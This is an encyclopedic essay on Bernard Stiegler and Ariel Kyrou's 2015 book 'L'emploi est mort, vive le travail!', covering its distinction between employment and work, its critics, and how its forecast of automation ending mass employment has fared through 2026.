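# Bernard Stiegler and Ariel Kyrou's "L'emploi est mort, vive le travail!" (2015)

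## The book, its authors and the French debate of 2015

*L'emploi est mort, vive le travail !* ("Employment is dead, long live work!") is a short French book from 2015. In it, the philosopher Bernard Stiegler argues that automation will make wage employment marginal, and that this may be a good thing. By employment he means anything people do for a wage, and by work an activity through which they develop by cultivating knowledge. He thinks most jobs leave so little room for work in this sense that it could revive if they disappeared, provided people had another source of income.

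The Paris publisher Mille et une nuits, part of Fayard, released the book in its pocket series Les Petits Libres, with the subtitle *Entretien avec Ariel Kyrou*. The whole book is a conversation in which Kyrou, a writer on digital culture, asks the questions, offers examples and occasionally objects. One of his objections is that Stiegler's idea of work is an "intellectual" one. The philosopher Fanny Lederlin, a later critic, mentions this objection in *Les dépossédés de l'open space* (2020), but only to say that the problem lies elsewhere. There seems to be no English translation, since the Stiegler page of *For Work / Against Work*, an online bibliography of debates about work, lists his other books under English titles and this one only in French.

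### Stiegler and Kyrou

Stiegler (1952–2020) came to philosophy by an odd road. He left the French Communist Party in 1976, worked on farms and in offices, owned a jazz bar, and then spent five years in prison for armed robbery, where he studied philosophy by correspondence. Jacques Derrida later supervised his doctorate. (In a passage of the book that Lederlin quotes, one of Kyrou's examples makes him think of John Coltrane. It helps to know about the jazz bar.)

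Stiegler's main work, *Technics and Time*, began to appear in 1994. Technics is his word for tools, machines, writing and everything else that people make and then live with. He argued that these things are a kind of memory, and that philosophers had mostly pushed them aside. A flint axe or a musical score preserves something that earlier people knew, and people born later can take it up without having lived through it. Solange Manche's *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* (2021) traces the project to a footnote in *Capital*, where Marx regretted the lack of a critical history of technology to match Darwin's history of nature's technology. This matters for a book on automation because if know-how can pass from people into things, people can also lose it that way. Stiegler calls this loss proletarianisation, and he applies the word to professionals and shoppers as well as factory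 workers.

Stiegler took a second idea, the *pharmakon*, from Derrida's reading of Plato. The Greek word means both remedy and poison. Plato's example was writing, which preserves what people know but also lets them stop remembering it. Stiegler applies the idea to every technique. In *Réinventer le travail sans l'emploi*, an essay for the Institut Diderot in Paris, Kyrou (2017) applies it to digital technologies. He writes that the new technologies, coupled with advertising profiles and behavioural marketing, feed a thirst for instant consumption and make people act by reflex, but that they help amateurs who use them to pursue something together each become more of an individual.

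Free time has the same two sides. In an interview with Kyrou (2015) for the magazine *Society* that December, Stiegler calls France's 35-hour week a failure. He blames it for strengthening consumerism when it could have cultivated a new relation to time, rather than for hurting the economy, which was the usual complaint.

Stiegler thinks every technique can heal or poison, which is how he can be so gloomy about machines and so hopeful about what might follow from them. But this idea can't be used to predict which outcome to expect. That depends almost entirely on the institutions around the technique, so his optimism about automation is justified only to the extent that the new institutions he proposes would work.

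In 2005 Stiegler founded Ars Industrialis, an association whose manifesto called for an "industrial politics of spirit". In 2006 he founded the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI), a research institute at the Centre Pompidou, which he directed. He tells Kyrou in *Society* that the association had spent ten years warning decision-makers that network technologies required them to rethink the whole economy, and that predators such as Amazon and Uber appeared because France and Europe declined to do so. This explanation fits Amazon poorly, because the company started in the United States in 1994, eleven years before Ars Industrialis.

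Stiegler had earlier been a director at the Institut national de l'audiovisuel, which trains many of the performers and technicians covered by the "intermittent scheme", the French unemployment insurance that pays them between short contracts. He knew this scheme firsthand, and the contributory income he proposes in the book borrows from it.

Kyrou was not a neutral questioner, since he belongs to the editorial collective of *Multitudes*, a journal that has defended a universal income and a tax on flows of money to pay for it. He also edits *Culture mobile*, a website on digital life, and likes to use science fiction to explore ideas. His 2017 essay opens in the New York of 2180 with a newspaper that runs without journalists, taken from a Philip K. Dick story. He and Stiegler kept writing together after the book. In February 2016 they signed a piece in *Libération* with Yann Moulier Boutang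 and Bruno Teboul against the "uberisation" of society, and that summer they published an article in *Multitudes* on contributory and universal income.

Kyrou raises the objections in the book as a friend, and they help Stiegler explain himself. Readers who want to see him debate an economist have to look elsewhere, for instance to *Révolution numérique* (Stiegler and Coutrot, 2017), a three-page exchange with Thomas Coutrot in the magazine *Santé et travail* on whether robots will end work or transform it.

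### The short book and the long one

Stiegler published a second, much longer book on the same subject in 2015, the first volume of *La Société automatique*, subtitled *L'avenir du travail* ("The future of work"). In it he sets out to analyse the foundations of the change, describe what is at stake and recommend measures. Its publisher, Fayard, presented full automation as something thinkers had long foreseen: Marx in 1857, Keynes in 1930, Norbert Wiener and Georges Friedmann in 1950, and Georges Elgozy in 1967. The volume's list of Stiegler's works already includes the conversation with Kyrou, so he presumably planned the two books as a pair. Polity published the 352-page English edition, *Automatic Society*, in November 2016.

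The conversation is far easier to read than Stiegler's usual prose, which is difficult even by the standards of French philosophy. The first sentence of *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, his chapter on the same themes, runs from "the advent of reticular reading and writing" to "the era of systemic stupidity". With Kyrou he talks about Picasso and his own vegetable garden. The dialogue form also lets Kyrou raise the obvious doubts.

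The interview form leaves little room for argument. The *Society* interview, which has the same two speakers, is a fair sample. In his first answer to Kyrou, Stiegler cites Bill Gates, researchers at Oxford and MIT, the sociologist Randall Collins and the consultancy Roland Berger without asking how any of them arrived at a figure. Kyrou challenges the conclusion by pointing out that earlier waves of automation transformed employment without killing it, but an interviewer can't easily check a dozen studies in the middle of a conversation. Anyone who wants the grounds for the forecast needs the long book or, better, the studies themselves.

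### Readers and reviewers

The short book got little notice of its own. Reviews are scarce, and the clearest trace of its launch in the press is Kyrou's five-page interview with Stiegler in *Society*. Kyrou had also questioned Stiegler in the book. The web address of the IRI's copy of the interview suggests September 2013, but the cutting is dated December 2015, and in it Stiegler discusses the taxi drivers' conflict with Uber that June. Kyrou's piece ends with a note recommending both of the 2015 books and crediting them to Stiegler alone.

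*Bernard Stiegler lost in disruption*, a hostile essay in Rhuthmos on Stiegler's later career, complains that he was producing a book every nine months, with so many invitations and opinion pieces that the media could no longer separate the promotion of a book from the analysis of it. It also calls the academic secondary literature more tribal than critical. The criticism is harsh and concerns his whole career, but it fits the *Society* interview uncomfortably well. The modest press coverage of *L'emploi est mort, vive le travail!* tells us little about the book's merits, because hardly anyone independent seems to have examined it when it came out.

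The most serious reading came five years later, when Lederlin opened her critique of contemporary work by comparing the book with Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995). She says that Stiegler and Rifkin both start from the premise that robots will replace people in most productive activities. Rifkin thought that work itself would disappear, at least as production. Stiegler thought that work had long been missing because employment had taken its place and its name, so the end of employment could be a liberation. Lederlin rejects the premise and sees human work persisting everywhere in a degraded form, much of it in care, cleaning or clicking for digital platforms. In English, Manche has criticised the wider "contributive economy" to which the proposal belongs, charging in her title that Stiegler made proletarianisation the problem when the problem was capitalism.

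### What a job carries in France

"L'emploi est mort, vive le travail!" declared employment dead in a country that had high unemployment and attached great importance to jobs. The unemployment rate had been around 10 per cent for several years, and it was still there in early 2017, when Jean-Claude Seys, the president of the Institut Diderot, cited that figure in his foreword to Kyrou's essay. In the essay, Kyrou gives the number of registered jobseekers with no work at all at the end of November 2016 as 3.47 million, or about 6.6 million when those with some hours of work and the other categories are included.

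People who had work were usually in wage employment, which the French call the *salariat*. Lederlin cites official statistics from the end of the decade showing that nine in ten of the French workforce were employees, and that 85 per cent of those employees had permanent contracts. An employee accepts an employer's authority in return for a wage and the social rights that come with it. Employer and employee both pay contributions on the wage, which build up a pension and a claim to unemployment benefit, and which historically paid for health cover as well. The contract also brings paid leave and a right to training. A permanent contract gives informal standing too, since landlords and banks commonly want to see one before they let a flat or lend money. A review in La Vie des idées (2023) makes the general point that when society recognises an activity as work, the activity gains pay, a legal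 existence and social protection all at once.

In such a system, mass job losses would reduce funding as well as pay, because contributions are levied on wages. Kyrou uses the sociologists' label for the French model, "conservative corporatist", and explains that people enter it through an occupational group, traditionally that of the male head of the family. He writes that the model would become absurd if machines did most of the jobs, unless we gave robots and algorithms pensions.

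He overstates the case when he says that protection depends on wage employment alone. By 2015 France had offered basic health cover to residents without a job for fifteen years, and it paid a minimum income, the RSA, to adults with almost no income. But the RSA is small, and a decent pension still requires a long career in wage employment, so people who lose that employment keep some protection but far less than they had.

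Stiegler tells Kyrou about a taxi driver he talked to in early July 2015, an African immigrant who had bought his licence on credit for 230,000 euros with help from his whole family, and who now believed it was worth nothing. Stiegler thinks speculation had ruined the old licence system, but he considers Uber's system worse. Uber drivers gave the platform 20 per cent of their takings and paid for their own cars, petrol and social contributions, while the company provided no social insurance, pension rights or training.

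Kyrou quotes a businessman who, defending Uber in *Le Monde*, said that drivers who used to work 35 hours a week as employees now work more than 60. These drivers had plenty of work but had lost the rights that come with a job in France. Even the philosopher Dominique Lecourt, who in his preface to Kyrou's essay doubts that automation means the final death of employment, concedes that wage employment under an employer's authority is weakening. This matters for how one reads Stiegler's title. He forecasts that machines will take the jobs over the next twenty years or so, but the rights attached to jobs can erode much sooner, without automation and while people still have work.

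## What Stiegler means by employment and by work

Stiegler distinguishes employment (*emploi*) from work (*travail*), two words that French speakers use almost interchangeably. He tells Kyrou in *Society* that employment is only what allows people to earn a wage. People look for a job to gain purchasing power, not to do a particular activity that suits their tastes. Work, whether or not it is paid, is what makes people develop as they carry out an activity they care about. Manche quotes a shorter definition, "that by which we cultivate knowledge". In *Demain, le temps des automates et le temps de la désautomatisation*, a seminar text from about 2014, Stiegler says that a footballer who trains to play well on Sunday is working, and so is Jean-Luc Godard when he makes a film. Stiegler himself works when he studies philosophy in the morning, although nobody asked him to and he doesn't do it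 for money.

An activity counts as employment because of its pay and as work because of what it does for the person, so the same activity can be both or neither. In his 2017 essay, Kyrou likewise defines employment as an activity that earns a wage, whatever its quality, nature or purpose, and he allows that a job sometimes becomes "real" work.

But both men also use "employment" in a narrower sense. In the seminar text, being employed means receiving purchasing power in return for submitting to procedures and protocols. In a passage of the book that Lederlin quotes, Stiegler equates employment with standardisation and "mechanical and stupid repetition". Kyrou, a few lines after his neutral definition, calls employment the blind and mechanical side of paid tasks and says work has nothing to do with it. By this definition, employees can't be working, however good their jobs are. The claim that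 employment destroys work is then true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about actual jobs. The wage definition is more useful because it leaves open whether employment destroys work.

Stiegler didn't invent the distinction. The philosopher André Gorz separates work from paid "work-employment" in much the same way in an interview that the journal *EcoRev'* published ten years after his death (Gorz, 2017). He says that work in the broad sense will last as long as humanity does.

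### The argument in steps

With the two words fixed, the argument of the book runs roughly as follows.

1. Work cultivates knowledge, and employment earns a wage. These are definitions. One can find them odd but not false.
2. Over two and a half centuries, industry has moved the knowledge of manual workers, then of technicians and managers, into machines and procedures. Consumers have lost knowledge too. This is a claim about history.
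3. Most jobs today therefore contain hardly any work. This is a claim about the present, and a sweeping one. Stiegler grants in the seminar text that some people still work, but he thinks there are very few.
4. People could lose their employment without losing their work. This follows from the definitions.
5. Once machines have taken the jobs, work can begin again. This is a prediction. It depends on whether the machines do take them, on people having another income, and on what they do with their time.

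Stiegler's definitions show only that someone without a job could still work, which is already clear from cases like a retired person who restores clocks. The much stronger claim in the title also requires that present jobs involve almost no work in his sense.

Stiegler supports that claim with examples. At Amazon, he writes, a device controls the employee remotely, and this degree of proletarianisation destroys people. In an interview about free software, Stiegler (2011) says that motivation in companies is about zero and thinks that only fear keeps people, even top managers, at their desks. He cites no survey for this. When Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, surveyed employees in 2015, about seven in ten reported that their job involved learning new things.

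Stiegler could answer this with the distinction he draws between knowledge and skills in the same interview. He says that engineers in biology who never learn the history of evolutionary theory have skills but no knowledge, and that an employer can get them to do anything because they don't realise what they are doing. On this view, many of the people in the Eurofound survey may only have learned a new procedure. That's a fair point about some training courses, but Stiegler gives no test that someone else could use to tell knowledge from skill in a job, so he can dismiss any counterexample.

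### How knowledge leaves people

In the historical part of his argument, Stiegler takes the term "proletarianisation" from Marx and changes its meaning. Marx defines proletarians as people who own no means of production and have to sell their labour power. He also describes them losing their craft to the machine, and Stiegler makes this loss the definition. A machine reproduces what workers know, deprives them of that knowledge and makes them dependent on it, so that they become only labour power. This power can be muscular, as in Marx's factory, but it can also be nervous or cognitive, so even well-paid office workers and executives can be proletarians.

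People also use tools and texts to pass on what they know, so transferring knowledge into things does not always have this effect. The harm comes from what Stiegler calls "an exteriorization without return", a phrase from *Automatic Society* that Manche quotes. When a composer puts music into a score, a pianist needs years of practice to take it back in and play it. A player piano performs the same piece from a paper roll, and its owner only needs to know how to work the pedals.

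Stiegler sorts the knowledge that people lose into three kinds. In *Le marketing détruit tous les outils du savoir*, Stiegler (2012) explains that *savoir-faire* covers trades and techniques, *savoir-vivre* covers social behaviour and common sense, and *savoir-penser* is the ability to theorise about one's experience. Manche shows how Stiegler ties each loss to a period. Nineteenth-century industry took the artisan's know-how, twentieth-century consumerism took knowledge of how to live, and digital systems are now taking theoretical knowledge. The losses accumulate, so people today suffer all three.

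Consumers are the least obvious of Stiegler's proletarians. He argues that people once learned how to live from one another, and that they now copy ways of life that marketing specialists have designed for them. To illustrate his third kind of loss, he likes to cite Alan Greenspan, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In Stiegler's account, Greenspan told the House of Representatives, when questioned about the 2008 crash, that he no longer understood the automated financial system. Stiegler takes this to show that Greenspan's economic knowledge had passed into the machines. In his October 2008 testimony, though, Greenspan mainly admitted that his own view of how markets work was flawed, because he had trusted banks to protect their shareholders, which is a mistake someone can make without a machine.

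### Leisure, free software and capabilities

Stiegler describes a life with more work and less employment by returning to an old sense of leisure, *otium*. In his account, otium was the nobility's privilege of acting as they saw fit and so developing themselves. Its opposite was *negotium*, or business, which he explains as calculation. Nobles who cultivated their passions often became scholars, poets or musicians. He tells Kyrou that Sunday was the otium of ordinary people. So when Kyrou asks whether nobody will work any more, Stiegler answers that, on the contrary, "we will work all the time".

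This explains his verdict on the 35-hour week. Free hours don't amount to otium if people have lost the knowledge to use them, and he thinks advertisers were waiting to fill them. He may be right, but he gives no evidence of how French employees spent the time. By his own definition many would have been working, since gardening and bringing up children both count. A worse problem with the historical model is that other people fed the nobles and washed their clothes. Lederlin, discussing Rifkin, borrows a phrase from Marx to describe this arrangement, which turns some people's whole lives into labour time to produce "free time for a class". Stiegler therefore needs machines to replace the servants completely.

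Free software is his main example of work under modern conditions. Programmers publish their code, and others may study it, change it and pass it on. In the 2011 interview Stiegler calls this a "deproletarianising" industrial model, because contributors develop their own knowledge by sharing it and because the line between producer and consumer blurs. He distinguishes contributing from taking part, which everyone on a social network does, and reserves "contributive" for an economy in which people develop through what they contribute. The seminar text also warns about the "Californian model", in which companies profit from people's wish to contribute by selling advertising around it.

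Free software is a good example of work, but a poor example of work without employment. The Linux Foundation reported in 2015 that paid developers did more than 80 per cent of Linux kernel development. The kernel is the core of the best-known free operating system. If Stiegler is right that these programmers cultivate and share knowledge, thousands of them were doing so as part of their jobs.

Stiegler borrows "capability" from the economist Amartya Sen, for whom it means what a person is really able to do and be, such as eating properly, reading, or avoiding an early death. Stiegler uses it to mean something closer to shared knowledge. In *Society* he defines it as people's ability to live together and strengthen their social cohesion. He then says that Sen showed in the 1970s that people in Bangladesh had a better life expectancy than people in Harlem because they had preserved their practical,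 social and spiritual knowledge.

Sen did compare the two places, but this version gets most of the details wrong. The comparison comes from a medical study that Colin McCord and Harold Freeman published in 1990, so it can't date from the 1970s. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen used it to point out that men in Bangladesh had a better chance than black men in Harlem of surviving to older ages, which is a narrower claim than one about everyone's life expectancy. He looked for the causes of such gaps in medical coverage, public health care, schooling, law and order, and violence, not in traditional know-how. Stiegler can borrow the word "capabilities" from Sen, but Sen's evidence doesn't support his use of it, because a clinic enlarges people's capabilities in Sen's sense even if nobody learns anything there, while in Stiegler's sense it would have to teach them something.

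### Some hard cases

Stiegler treats Uber drivers as an easy case. He tells Kyrou that driving for Uber is the opposite of work and a caricature of employment, which he already considers a caricature. Strictly, the drivers aren't in employment, since Uber pays them no wage. He objects that the company treats them as a crowd of individuals with no relation to one another, whereas he wants groups that argue and make their own rules. The *Libération* article against "uberisation" also covers platforms such as Lyft, TaskRabbit and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which operate with little infrastructure, few salaried staff and many independent workers, in a passage that Kyrou reuses in his 2017 essay. These are good reasons to dislike Uber, but they mostly concern income and rights. A driver with a permanent contract and a pension would still follow the app's directions, and a licensed taxi driver who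 lets a satnav replace his memory of the streets has lost knowledge too.

A hospital nurse has a wage and a great deal of knowledge, so she is both employed and working. She could lose the work while keeping the job. Lederlin describes managers who measure care with statistics and automate tasks until the job loses its meaning. This is proletarianisation in Stiegler's sense, but the obvious remedy is to change how the hospital manages its nurses. Work can in principle survive without employment, but a nurse who lost her job would also lose her patients, colleagues and equipment, and with them most of her work.

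Stiegler explicitly counts unpaid parenting as work. Knowing how to raise children is a form of knowledge, and he notes that French family allowances have recognised its value since the 1930s. But neither of his terms seems to cover a chore that every household needs done, such as mopping the kitchen floor for the thousandth time. Doing this at home earns no wage, so it isn't employment, and it teaches nothing new, so it hardly seems to be work.

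The Wikipedia editor is the example that best fits Stiegler's argument. According to the seminar text, the encyclopedia runs on 50 employees and 800,000 regular contributors, and bots make all these contributions possible. (The staff figure is too low, since the foundation behind the site had around 200 employees by then, but contributors still far outnumbered staff.) Automation here supports people who learn and teach without a wage, as Stiegler hopes it will everywhere, but these people can do so because they have something else to live on.

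AI systems now sometimes solve a problem before a mathematician who has spent years on it. In *Bifurquer, excerpt from the book supervised by Bernard Stiegler*, a collective work of 2020, Stiegler maintains that work can't be automated, because it consists of human beings transmitting, sharing and transforming knowledge. If work is human by definition, a machine's proof doesn't refute this claim, but the claim then doesn't mean that people can't be overtaken by machines. According to the excerpt, work also produces improbable new departures that simple calculation can't model. This is a factual claim, and a machine's discovery of a new proof is evidence against it.

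The mathematician hasn't necessarily stopped working, though. She still has what she learned in her years on the problem, and she can study the machine's proof and explain it to students. Stiegler's mornings with philosophy were no less work because others had read the same books. She would become a proletarian only if she gave up trying to understand the proofs. She has lost the chance to be first and the recognition that comes with it, but Stiegler's definition of work doesn't cover either.

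### An intellectual's idea of work?

Kyrou objects in the book that this idea of work is an intellectual's. Stiegler's examples elsewhere largely answer him. In the 2011 interview, Stiegler includes making a *pot-au-feu* and playing football among the kinds of knowledge through which people become themselves. The objection still has some force, because a philosopher who loves his mornings of study will easily believe that people with free time would choose to learn, and much of the hopeful half of the argument depends on that belief.

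Lederlin's more basic objection starts from a distinction that Hannah Arendt drew in *The Human Condition* (1958) between labour and work. Labour keeps the body alive. It follows the endless cycle of biological need and leaves nothing behind, because people consume the result, such as a meal, almost as soon as they have produced it. Work has a beginning and an end, and makes tools, houses and other objects that outlast their makers and give people a stable world to share. (Arendt's third category, action, is what people do together in public life.) Éduscol's *Travail et œuvre*, a text for French philosophy teachers, stresses that Arendt sharply opposes labour and work.

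In French, Arendt's "labour" is *travail* and her "work" is *œuvre*. Lederlin objects that Stiegler gives *travail* the role of *œuvre*. In her view, he confines exploitation to employment and so keeps "real" work pure, free of a boss's orders and of trivial, repetitive tasks such as looking after oneself, one's children or one's street. A passage that Manche quotes supports her reading. In it, Stiegler says that work is what people used to call *ouvrage*, a piece of work, and links the word to *ouvrir*, to open, since a worker "opens a world".

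Stiegler's idea of work only partly matches Arendt's. He counts a Sunday football match and a morning's reading as work, though neither leaves a lasting object, because he cares about what happens to the person rather than what remains in the world. This lets him include much of the work of caring for others, such as parenting. *Bifurquer* also turns to the sociologist Richard Sennett to get past Arendt's opposition between work and labour. Sennett finds the desire to do a job well for its own sake in all skilled activity, and the excerpt applies this to doctors and parents as well as programmers and artists. But the same passage still separates work from labour, so it again excludes the repetitive tasks.

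The rest of Lederlin's objection is serious. Stiegler values care for the knowledge it involves, but the sick and the very young need someone to feed and wash them whether or not anyone learns from it. Gorz avoided this difficulty by defining work as shaping *and maintaining* the place where people live, which includes chores such as cleaning the kitchen floor.

Kyrou moved some way towards Lederlin's position three years before her. In the 2017 essay he complains that decision-makers dismiss care, teaching and personal services as unproductive and pay them accordingly, although this work demands intelligence and empathy. He wants society to value these jobs more, and he describes the work of the future as a combination of *œuvre*, care and personal singularity. This improves on the definition, but it covers the skilled and attentive side of care better than the drudgery. He also says that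 a machine can hardly match a cleaner's dexterity at an affordable price. If so, automation could leave the least rewarding tasks to people, and someone would have to do them for a wage or be forced to do them unpaid.

### Generative AI

Some of Stiegler's collaborators have since applied his vocabulary to chatbots. The most prominent is the philosopher Anne Alombert, who wrote *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity", 2025). In *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), she begins, like Stiegler, with Plato's discussion of writing, where she finds the question of how a new technical medium affects the way people remember, pass on and practise what they know.

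This account applies well to chatbots, which exteriorise more than writing did. A written page stores sentences that somebody has composed, while a language model also composes sentences, so the knowledge at risk is *savoir-penser*. The idea of exteriorisation without return helps distinguish good uses from bad ones. A student who argues with a model's draft and rewrites it takes some knowledge back in, unlike one who submits the draft unread. A teacher can check by asking the student to explain the essay, which makes this test more practical than the one Stiegler offered for jobs.

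In an office, the same loss of knowledge may not free employees from their jobs, as Stiegler expected it to. He argues that proletarianisation prepares a job for automation, and he adds "so much the better", since the employee is then free. A sociologist discussed in a 2025 review in La Vie des idées finds that digital tools and AI redefine people's tasks and multiply the forms of proletarianisation without making the workers disappear. If that happens, Stiegler will be right that workers lose their knowledge, but they will keep their jobs instead of being freed from them.

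## The forecast that automation will end mass employment

Stiegler expected automation to take employees' jobs as well as their knowledge. He told Kyrou in December 2015 that wage jobs would not disappear completely but would become a minor part of society over the next 20 years, or by about 2035. He also cited an estimate by the consultancy Roland Berger that machines would take a fifth of French jobs, or three million, by 2025. In the seminar text of about 2014, he predicts a faster decline, with an enormous loss of jobs within ten years and a steep rise in unemployment, and declares employment finished.

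The Roland Berger figures he gives, a fifth of jobs and three million jobs, are inconsistent. About 26 million people had jobs in France in 2015, so a fifth would have been more than five million. Three million was about one job in nine, and losing that many would still have been a catastrophe.

### Why the new machines would be different

Stiegler claims that machines can take over any task that people can reduce to a formal procedure. His examples include working a supermarket till, carrying parcels, driving a lorry, indexing legal documents and analysing medical symptoms. Kyrou objects that employment survived earlier automation under Taylorism, which split work into small, timed movements. Stiegler replies that the older machines still needed people, mostly as cogs, like Chaplin in *Modern Times*. He thinks robots and big data have made employees useless.

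Stiegler adds that users now do some of the work unpaid, because the data they leave behind replaces paid staff. In his 2017 essay, Kyrou illustrates this with Facebook, which ran on its users' activity with fewer than 15,000 employees, while General Motors had up to 800,000 at its peak. Stiegler also claims that new activities will not create enough jobs to replace the lost ones. He thinks Joseph Schumpeter's "creative destruction", in which innovation destroys some jobs and creates others, hardly works any more.

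The seminar text also explains why the change would come suddenly. Once enough companies buy robots, economies of scale lower their price, so more companies buy them, and a chain reaction follows.

The forecast depends on the claim about new jobs, because the other claims show at most that many existing jobs will disappear, and jobs disappear all the time in any economy. Yet Stiegler gives hardly any argument for the claim about new jobs. He says that research teams from Oxford to MIT have demonstrated it, but the Oxford researchers hadn't tried to.

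### What the studies counted

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford produced the best-known figure in this debate in *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that 47 per cent of American employees worked in occupations at high risk of automation. They used an American database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations and judged by hand whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks involved, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on these judgements, using nine features that make a job hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and those above 70 per cent counted as high risk.

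Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do these jobs within a decade or two. They expressly did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, and they did not count new jobs.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that 9 per cent of jobs in the United States were at high risk, using the same 70 per cent threshold. They started from Frey and Osborne's scores but looked at individual workers instead of whole occupations. The Oxford study gave two bookkeepers the same score even if one worked alone on the ledgers and the other spent half the day talking to clients. Arntz and her colleagues estimated each person's risk from a survey that had asked people what they did at work. Frey and Osborne had put bookkeeping clerks at 98 per cent, but only about a quarter of those in the survey worked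 without any teamwork or face-to-face contact. Most jobs combined tasks that are easy to automate with others that are not, and few of these jobs had an estimated risk above 70 per cent.

The same gap appears in the French figures. Kyrou reports that Roland Berger put 42 per cent of jobs at risk, against 9 per cent in the later work. He thinks the low figures may be right in the short term, but objects that they cover only repetitive procedures and treat a job as safe if one major task in it is hard to automate. He also says the high figures measure a potential, not an observed reality. He is more careful here than Stiegler, who speaks of jobs "lost".

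Both methods describe jobs as they were at the time and don't predict unemployment. They leave out what the machines cost, whether the law and customers will accept them, and any job that didn't yet exist. The 9 per cent figure can also miss job losses, because a job that loses 30 per cent of its tasks stays well below the threshold, but the employer may still need fewer people to do it.

In his foreword to Kyrou's essay, Seys imagines ten people doing the same job when machines take over 30 per cent of their tasks. He says the employer will obviously reorganise the remaining work around seven people. The example is plausible, since McKinsey's researchers, whom Kyrou cites, thought machines could already do about that share of the work in 60 per cent of occupations.

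Seven people are enough only if output stays the same. Each now produces 10/7 of what a worker produced before, or about 1.43 times as much, so output has to grow by 43 per cent for the employer to need all ten. That is 3.6 per cent a year over ten years, or 1.8 per cent a year over twenty. In the foreword, Seys also uses 1.8 per cent as a possible long-run rate of productivity growth, and he gives the general rule that employment does not fall as long as the economy grows at least as fast as productivity.

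All ten could also stay if each worked 30 per cent less, which would shorten the French 35-hour week to 24.5 hours. The same machines can lead to redundancies, higher output or more free time, and we can't predict which from a study of tasks.

### Objections from French economists and sociologists

The sociologist Dominique Méda doubts the forecast because people have made it so often before. In a 2016 paper for the International Labour Organization, which Kyrou discusses, she cites studies of earlier decades in which new jobs roughly replaced the lost ones. She also quotes the economist Jean Gadrey on a 1978 French report in which Simon Nora and Alain Minc warned that computers would turn certain sectors into "the steel industry" of tomorrow. Gadrey notes that employment has since grown most in those sectors. In *L'avenir du travail et de l'emploi à l'heure du numérique* (2017), Méda sets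 out both sides of the dispute, including the hope that new needs such as the energy transition will create jobs.

Kyrou accepts the reminder about Nora and Minc but warns against treating Schumpeter's idea as always true, since automation is far more powerful than it was fifty years ago. He's right that past failures don't refute the next forecast, but they do count against the way of reasoning that produced them. Nora and Minc could see which jobs computers threatened but not which jobs would come later, and Stiegler gives no reason to think that he can foresee new jobs either.

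Some of Kyrou's own evidence supports Méda. He cites an Institut Montaigne study finding that the number of childminders and family helpers in France rose from about 176,000 in 1990 to 663,800 in 2012, while secretarial and unskilled factory jobs collapsed. Kyrou takes this as a sign that the labour market is splitting into very good jobs and very bad ones. He has reason to worry about the pay, but childminding and family help still added nearly half a million wage jobs over the period.

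In *Le futur du travail*, the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell (2022), who studies car factories, argues against the idea that machines simply replace people. He cites a 1960s chemical plant with 1,000 employees. After the plant automated, the number of production workers fell from 700 to 550 and the number of maintenance workers rose from 300 to 450, so the total didn't change. Tesla's factory in Fremont employed around 10,000 people in 2018, although it was supposedly a model of production without workers, and Elon Musk admitted that the company had automated too much.

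Carbonell also discusses the supermarket till, the first job on Stiegler's list. French shops began installing self-checkouts in the early 2000s, and unions expected them to eliminate tens or even hundreds of thousands of jobs. Twenty years later, only 57 per cent of the larger supermarkets had them. The machines were expensive, customers scanned more slowly than cashiers, and shops often added self-checkouts when they expanded instead of removing the ordinary tills. Where staff numbers fell, Carbonell says, shops had used the high turnover of cashiers to reorganise without replacing those who left. He presents this as different from automation, but it still leaves fewer jobs for people looking for work as cashiers.

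In his best-known example, new jobs made up for the lost ones for thirty years and then stopped doing so. American banks employed about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, but banks opened more branches. Since 2010 the number of tellers has fallen by roughly a third, as customers have switched to banking on their phones.

Carbonell mainly argues that technology degrades work more often than it abolishes it. Order pickers in some French warehouses used to plan the whole pallet in their heads. Now a voice in a headset tells them which parcel to take next, and they are 10 to 15 per cent more productive. In his 2025 book, Carbonell extends the argument to AI under the name "augmented Taylorism". Jarrige explains in *Le travail au temps de l'IA* that one of Carbonell's cases is translators, who keep working but spend their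 time correcting a machine's mistakes.

Stiegler could accept all of this. He thinks proletarianisation prepares a job for automation, so to him a picker who only obeys a headset would look like the last stage before a robot. Carbonell could reply that this last stage has lasted more than a century. They disagree about what comes next, and a warehouse that still employs pickers is consistent with both views.

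In *En attendant les robots* (2019), Antonio Casilli, another sociologist, describes workers, mostly in poorer countries, who label images or moderate posts for very little money so that automated systems can function. Jarrige summarises his conclusion as a shift of work towards these people instead of a great replacement by machines. This is a good objection to Stiegler's claim that the new machines don't need people, but it weakens his forecast about employment less, because click workers seldom have a wage contract. Stiegler himself tells Kyrou about an army of people who earn as little as a thousandth of a dollar per click, with no social insurance. If a French company replaced its clerks with software and a crowd of click workers abroad, Casilli's conclusion and Stiegler's forecast would both be correct.

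If jobs survive but get worse, politics should perhaps concentrate on improving them. A year after his 2017 exchange with Stiegler, Coutrot, an economist who had long studied working conditions, published *Libérer le travail*, in which he argues that employees should have much more say in how they do their work. Stiegler's seminar text contains an answer to this kind of programme. He thinks people can delay the harm from automation but that fighting to prevent it is futile, and he accuses the parties of the left of refusing to face this. His answer works only if the forecast is right, because if most people are still employees in 2035, what happens to them at work will matter a great deal.

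### The record up to late 2026

The 2025 deadline has passed. France had 1.3 million more payroll jobs at the end of that year than at the end of 2019, according to *Au quatrième trimestre 2025, l'emploi salarié est quasi stable* (2026) from Insee, the national statistics institute. It had already added about a million between 2015 and 2019. In theory, machines could still have taken Roland Berger's three million jobs, because a total doesn't show how many jobs ended and how many began. Even then, Stiegler's argument would fail, because new jobs would have more than made up for the loss, which he said would not happen.

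Unemployment fell from around 10 per cent when the book came out to 8.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Insee's *Au troisième trimestre 2026, le taux de chômage s'établit à 8,2 %* (2026), although it had risen by 0.4 points in a year.

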